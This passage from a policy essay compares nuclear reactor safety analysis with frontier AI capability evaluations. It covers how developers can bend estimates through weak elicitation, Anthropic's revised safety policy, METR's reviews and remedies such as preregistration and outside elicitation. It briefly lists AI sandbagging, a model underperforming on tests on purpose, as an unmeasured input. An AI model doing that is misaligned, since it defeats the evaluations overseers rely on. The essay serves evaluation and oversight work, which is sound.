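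A demand for zero risk goes further than reactor regulation does. Before 1975, regulators argued that physical barriers reduced the consequences of even the worst accident to effectively zero. They had to abandon this argument after experts recognized in 1966 that a meltdown could breach the barriers, and they have since argued that severe accidents are sufficiently unlikely. Nuclear regulators also never had a complete list of possible accidents, as Three Mile Island showed. A list of severe AI scenarios could likewise be useful even if it is incomplete, provided that someone keeps looking for missing scenarios.

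### Realistic estimates where there are data, bounds where there are not

The IAEA reports that reactor analysts often mix the methods within a single calculation. They tend to use realistic values for inputs with plenty of data and conservative values where data are scarce. The NRC's own demonstration of BEPU mixed them in this way. The approach might be applied to AI as follows.

| Part of the estimate | Available evidence | Treatment and label |
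|---|---|---|
| Choice of test tasks | The model's results on each task | Realistic, with a statistical range |
| Better prompting and tools | Gains measured on similar models | Realistic if there are enough cases, otherwise a bound |
| Fine-tuning by attackers | The developer's own attempt, if it made one | Realistic if tested, otherwise a bound |
| Damage from a biological attack | Very little | A bound or a broad band |
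| Sandbagging | No reliable measure of its size | An assumption, with the evidence for it |

In the invented evaluation described earlier, a model fails if the ratio of its estimated task length to the dangerous length is above 1. Suppose the evaluator has good data on only two of the four uncertain inputs, prompting and progress before the next test. If the evaluator combines those two statistically and keeps the cautious values for attackers' fine-tuning and the dangerous length, the ratio is 1.92 and the model fails.

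| Inputs treated realistically | Inputs kept at a bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 2.88 |
| Prompting, progress | Fine-tuning, dangerous length | 1.92 |
| Prompting, progress, fine-tuning | Dangerous length | 1.20 |
| All four | None | 0.72 |

These figures assume that the four inputs are independent and that new data confirm the original ranges. The model passes only when the evaluator has data on all four inputs. Each measurement after the first lowers the ratio, which gives the developer a reason to pay for it. But a measurement could reveal a larger gain than expected and raise the ratio.

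The labels matter because the two middle results are neither 95th percentiles nor full worst cases, so they don't give the probability of a crossing. A reviewer who sees a ratio of 1.20 with one bound remaining knows that the verdict now depends on where danger begins, and that further work on prompting may be less useful.

The mixed option also gives developers more room to choose the values that suit them. A company could call its data extensive whenever the realistic value is lower, and keep a bound wherever the difference is harmless. To prevent this, the company would have to state before the test how many cases it requires, and how similar the models they come from must be, before it replaces a bound with a realistic estimate.

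## Developer incentives and trust in each kind of estimate

AI developers usually choose the assumptions, run the tests and write up the results of evaluations that could require them to delay a release or pay for extra safeguards. When several assumptions are defensible, even an honest developer that is eager to release a model has a reason to prefer the ones that allow it. Reactor operators have a similar conflict of interest, and many used the margin that realistic calculations revealed to run their plants at higher power.

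### How developers can bend each method

A realistic estimate has many inputs that a developer can adjust. The earlier hypothetical model solved 40 of 100 tasks, against a threshold of 60. Suppose an impartial evaluator expects better elicitation to add 6 points, with a standard deviation of 8. The 95% upper limit is then 61.4, which is above the threshold, so the model fails. Any one of the changes in the table would let the model pass, and each is small enough to defend.

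| Change | Measured score | Expected gain | Standard deviation of the gain | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 6 | 8 | 61.4 |
| Lower expected gain | 40 | 4 | 8 | 59.4 |
| Narrower range | 40 | 6 | 5 | 57.5 |
| Weaker elicitation in the test | 37 | 6 | 8 | 58.4 |

Outsiders would find the weaker elicitation hardest to detect, because they can't tell from a published calculation how hard the testers tried. A developer can also do the calculation properly and then publish only the convenient part. Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of a report that AI might already have more than doubled the speed of its research, but left this out of the public version in August 2026. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

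A conservative method has fewer inputs, and readers can usually see them, so a developer under pressure is more likely to change the rule. Anthropic dropped its sixfold compute buffer about a year after introducing it. It also replaced its threshold for automated research two weeks after writing that the old one was becoming difficult to rule out. The company gave reasons for both changes, and the timing alone does not show that convenience influenced them.

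Developers may also be cautious only where caution adds little burden. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections as a precaution when it expected to need them soon anyway. Higher thresholds would have required very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic itself has argued this gave it an incentive not to declare those thresholds crossed.

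A developer that assumes its model is dangerous can avoid finding out how dangerous it is. Skipping that measurement can be a sensible use of staff time, but it leaves the company without a baseline for judging when a later model reaches the next threshold, and governments don't learn how fast the danger is growing.

| Way to bend the estimate | Method | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
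| Favorable inputs or narrow ranges | Realistic | The inputs, if the developer lists them, and old ranges against later results |
| Weak elicitation | Both | Another team's score for the same model |
| Relaxing a rule that binds | Conservative | Earlier versions of the policy |
| Caution only where it is cheap | Conservative | Whether the developer treats doubts about costly thresholds the same way |
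| Assuming instead of measuring | Conservative | Whether the developer published any measurement |

A conservative rule is easier to check on the day of publication than a realistic estimate, provided the developer states the rule in numbers. To check a realistic estimate, an outsider usually needs access to the company's data or has to wait to see what happens.

### What the published reports support

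AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) reviews the leading developers' evaluation reports. It mainly criticizes the companies for publishing test results, often strong ones, and then declaring the models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

In biology, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would change it. Google DeepMind gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic published limits for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests decided the outcome. The critique calls two of these limits absurd, including the one for the trial in which novices planned a biological attack.

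The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges, but the company did not say what score would indicate danger. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model on a group of three simulated networks, two of which the earlier model had already passed.

Several examples concern elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet, but METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. When it later gave the model credit for several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict would have changed in both cases.

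Anthropic also changed how it used one test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wrote that a set of biology questions had become too easy to be useful for ruling out a dangerous capability. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on those questions and did not mention its earlier view.

AI Lab Watch says its elicitation examples are cherry-picked because too little is public for a systematic study. Its critique also shows only that the companies' arguments were weak, so their conclusions may still have been true. In one case, better elicitation greatly raised the score on a Meta hacking test. Meta's test therefore could not support its conclusion that the model was not dangerous, although that conclusion was correct.

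Two academic papers support the complaint about missing information. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent releases with a reporting standard called STREAM and asked developers to be more open where they still disclose little.

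### From preset safeguards to argued cases

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy specified safeguards in advance for each capability threshold, and the company implied that it would pause if it could not put them in place. Version 3 replaced most of this with risk reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. For the higher thresholds, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

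Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. The company concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

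Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise but use an existing escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, and think the second would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that each increase in risk was small. They also welcome the policy's coverage of models that Anthropic uses internally, and note that the company did not weaken any existing safeguard.

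They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, because reporting a high risk won't provoke the reaction that breaking a promise would. Some critics have lost trust in the company and complain that it let people believe the promise to pause was binding. Others say the commitment in the old policy was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, so that it will "effectively be grading its own homework".

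In 1988 the NRC allowed a new method of calculation for reactors but kept the same temperature limit, so anyone could see what had changed. Anthropic, by contrast, simultaneously revised its threshold for automated research, the consequences of crossing it, and the kind of evidence required. An outsider can't easily tell how much of the freedom Anthropic gained came from better evidence and how much from a looser standard.

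The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic therefore still has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so can now lead to outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. The company has invited more scrutiny than these rules require.

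Anthropic also relies on its staff to object if the public version of its risk report is misleading. At least 200 employees see the full report, but they will object only if they think it is safe. The policy promises to protect people from retaliation if they report possible violations. It also says that a non-disparagement clause in any agreement the company offers will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

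### What METR found at Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey in detail.

The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act at any probability above 1%, and the survey could not have shown that the probability was 1% or less. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

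The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, because the question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five of the 16 employees nevertheless chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found no reason in them to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but warned that people may be less willing to report a high risk in conversation than in a survey.

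METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. An outsider told only that METR agreed would have missed most of what the review found. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the description of the missing answer in response to the review.

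METR's access grew during the year, while its freedom to publish the evidence did not.

| METR's review | What it could examine | Anthropic's control | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The risk report, private supplements and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
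| November, pace of research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction | Most of the key evidence |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. An earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company withheld anything important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

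The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the November assessment. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, a wider range than the statistical interval around its benchmark estimate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but said this was also substantially uncertain.

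METR could state its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose whether they depended on anything it could not publish. It disclosed that they did. Anthropic said it redacted material to avoid helping other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

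That makes METR's own independence important. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admitted that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access. Midway through the project, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR had no power to require it.

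Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it examines, and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has disclosed some of these ties, including a research center it shares with employees of AI companies.

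METR's conclusions appear independent. It called the evidence in one risk report inadequate, and found it plausible that models covered by another had already crossed a threshold. But the point about authority is right, and better terms have only partly addressed it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

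METR's review of the August risk report also came late. The report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, and METR published its review on November 5, sixteen weeks later. By then Anthropic had released a newer model.

### What a reactor regulator can demand

Reactor companies also have trade secrets, so the public often sees only an edited version of a company's accident analysis, but the NRC sees the full one. Under Appendix K, an operator must describe its model in enough detail for a technical review and hand over the complete computer program if the agency asks. These duties are in addition to the 30-day rule for reporting errors and the agency's power to reject an analysis.

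Developers can therefore keep evidence from the public and still face serious scrutiny, if someone with authority can see all of it. METR came close to this with part of Anthropic's evidence, but it could not demand more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic over METR's latest findings. A subpoena could bring out the evidence once, whereas a regulator would see it routinely.

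A developer could easily copy the rule on errors by promising to report within 30 days any finding, its own or anyone else's, that a published score was too low by more than a set amount. Anthropic scored a model at 0.21 after METR had got 0.51 from it, and no such rule required the company to explain the difference.

Reviewers need a clear claim to check, as well as access and authority. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and that the science behind such claims is at an early stage. An NRC reviewer has a calculated temperature, a limit and a set of experiments, whereas someone reviewing a company's judgment that a risk is "low" first has to find out what observation would contradict it. Even the NRC, though, approved calculations that used an optimistic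 heat-transfer formula.

### Remedies

Developers could preregister their assumptions by recording the inputs, the amount of elicitation and the passing score before a test begins. A developer that did so could not quietly lower the expected gain from 6 points to 4 after seeing the result. But someone else has to be able to see the record. OpenAI did not share its preregistered biology thresholds with METR, so METR could not check whether the company had kept to them. If publishing the record would help people game a test, the developer could give it to a reviewer instead. A company could still choose lenient assumptions at the start, but critics would have a fixed set of assumptions to challenge.

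Publishing both the conservative bound and the realistic estimate would take little more work than publishing one. If both are on the same side of the threshold, the choice of method doesn't affect the decision. If they are on different sides, as with 62 and 57.5 in the first example, readers can see that the decision depends on the method and ask which assumptions account for the difference. Publishing both would also make it harder for summaries to omit the uncertainty. AP (2026) summarized METR's finding as development "around twice as quickly" and left out the range from 1.3 to 3, which a company could include in its own summary.

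Scoring old forecasts would expose developers whose ranges are too narrow. The score must also penalize limits that are needlessly high, or a developer could look reliable by always setting very high ones. Statisticians' standard penalty for a 95% upper limit is 0.05 times the distance between the limit and the outcome if the outcome is below the limit, and 0.95 times that distance if it is above. Suppose three developers forecast how many points better elicitation will add to an evaluation score, and the actual gain is 12 points.

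| Forecast upper limit | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 8 points | 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 |
| 14 points | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 |
| 60 points | 0.05 × 48 = 2.4 |

Over many forecasts, a developer gets the lowest average penalty by stating the limit it really believes. Outside experts need scoring too. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Scoring is slow and works only when someone later learns the answer, so it suits forecasts of elicitation gains much better than estimates of catastrophic harm.

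Outside elicitation can expose weak elicitation by the developer, which is the manipulation that is hardest to see. If an independent team gets a much higher score from the same model, readers learn roughly how weak the developer's attempt was. The team would need good access, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and a large computing budget, but groups like METR are small. The team would not have to repeat every test. If it picked a few at random after the developer had submitted all its results, the developer would have a reason to do every test well. A matching score would be weaker evidence than a much higher one, because both teams might have missed the same method.

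Regulators or customers could also apply wider margins to unverified claims. In the hypothetical test, suppose an outside team has confirmed that the standard deviation of the elicitation gain is 5 points. The upper limit is 57.5 and the model passes. If the developer offers the same figure but lets nobody check it, a regulator could double it to 10. The upper limit then becomes 64.3 and the model fails. A company could still keep its methods secret, but its upper limit would be almost 7 points higher.

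Widening unverified ranges would give a developer that wants to release its model a reason to let others examine the evidence. How much to widen them is a judgment that past results could guide. If unverified ranges had usually proved half as wide as they should have been, doubling them would be fair. But a company has little reason to impose this penalty on itself, so someone else must be able to reject the narrower range.
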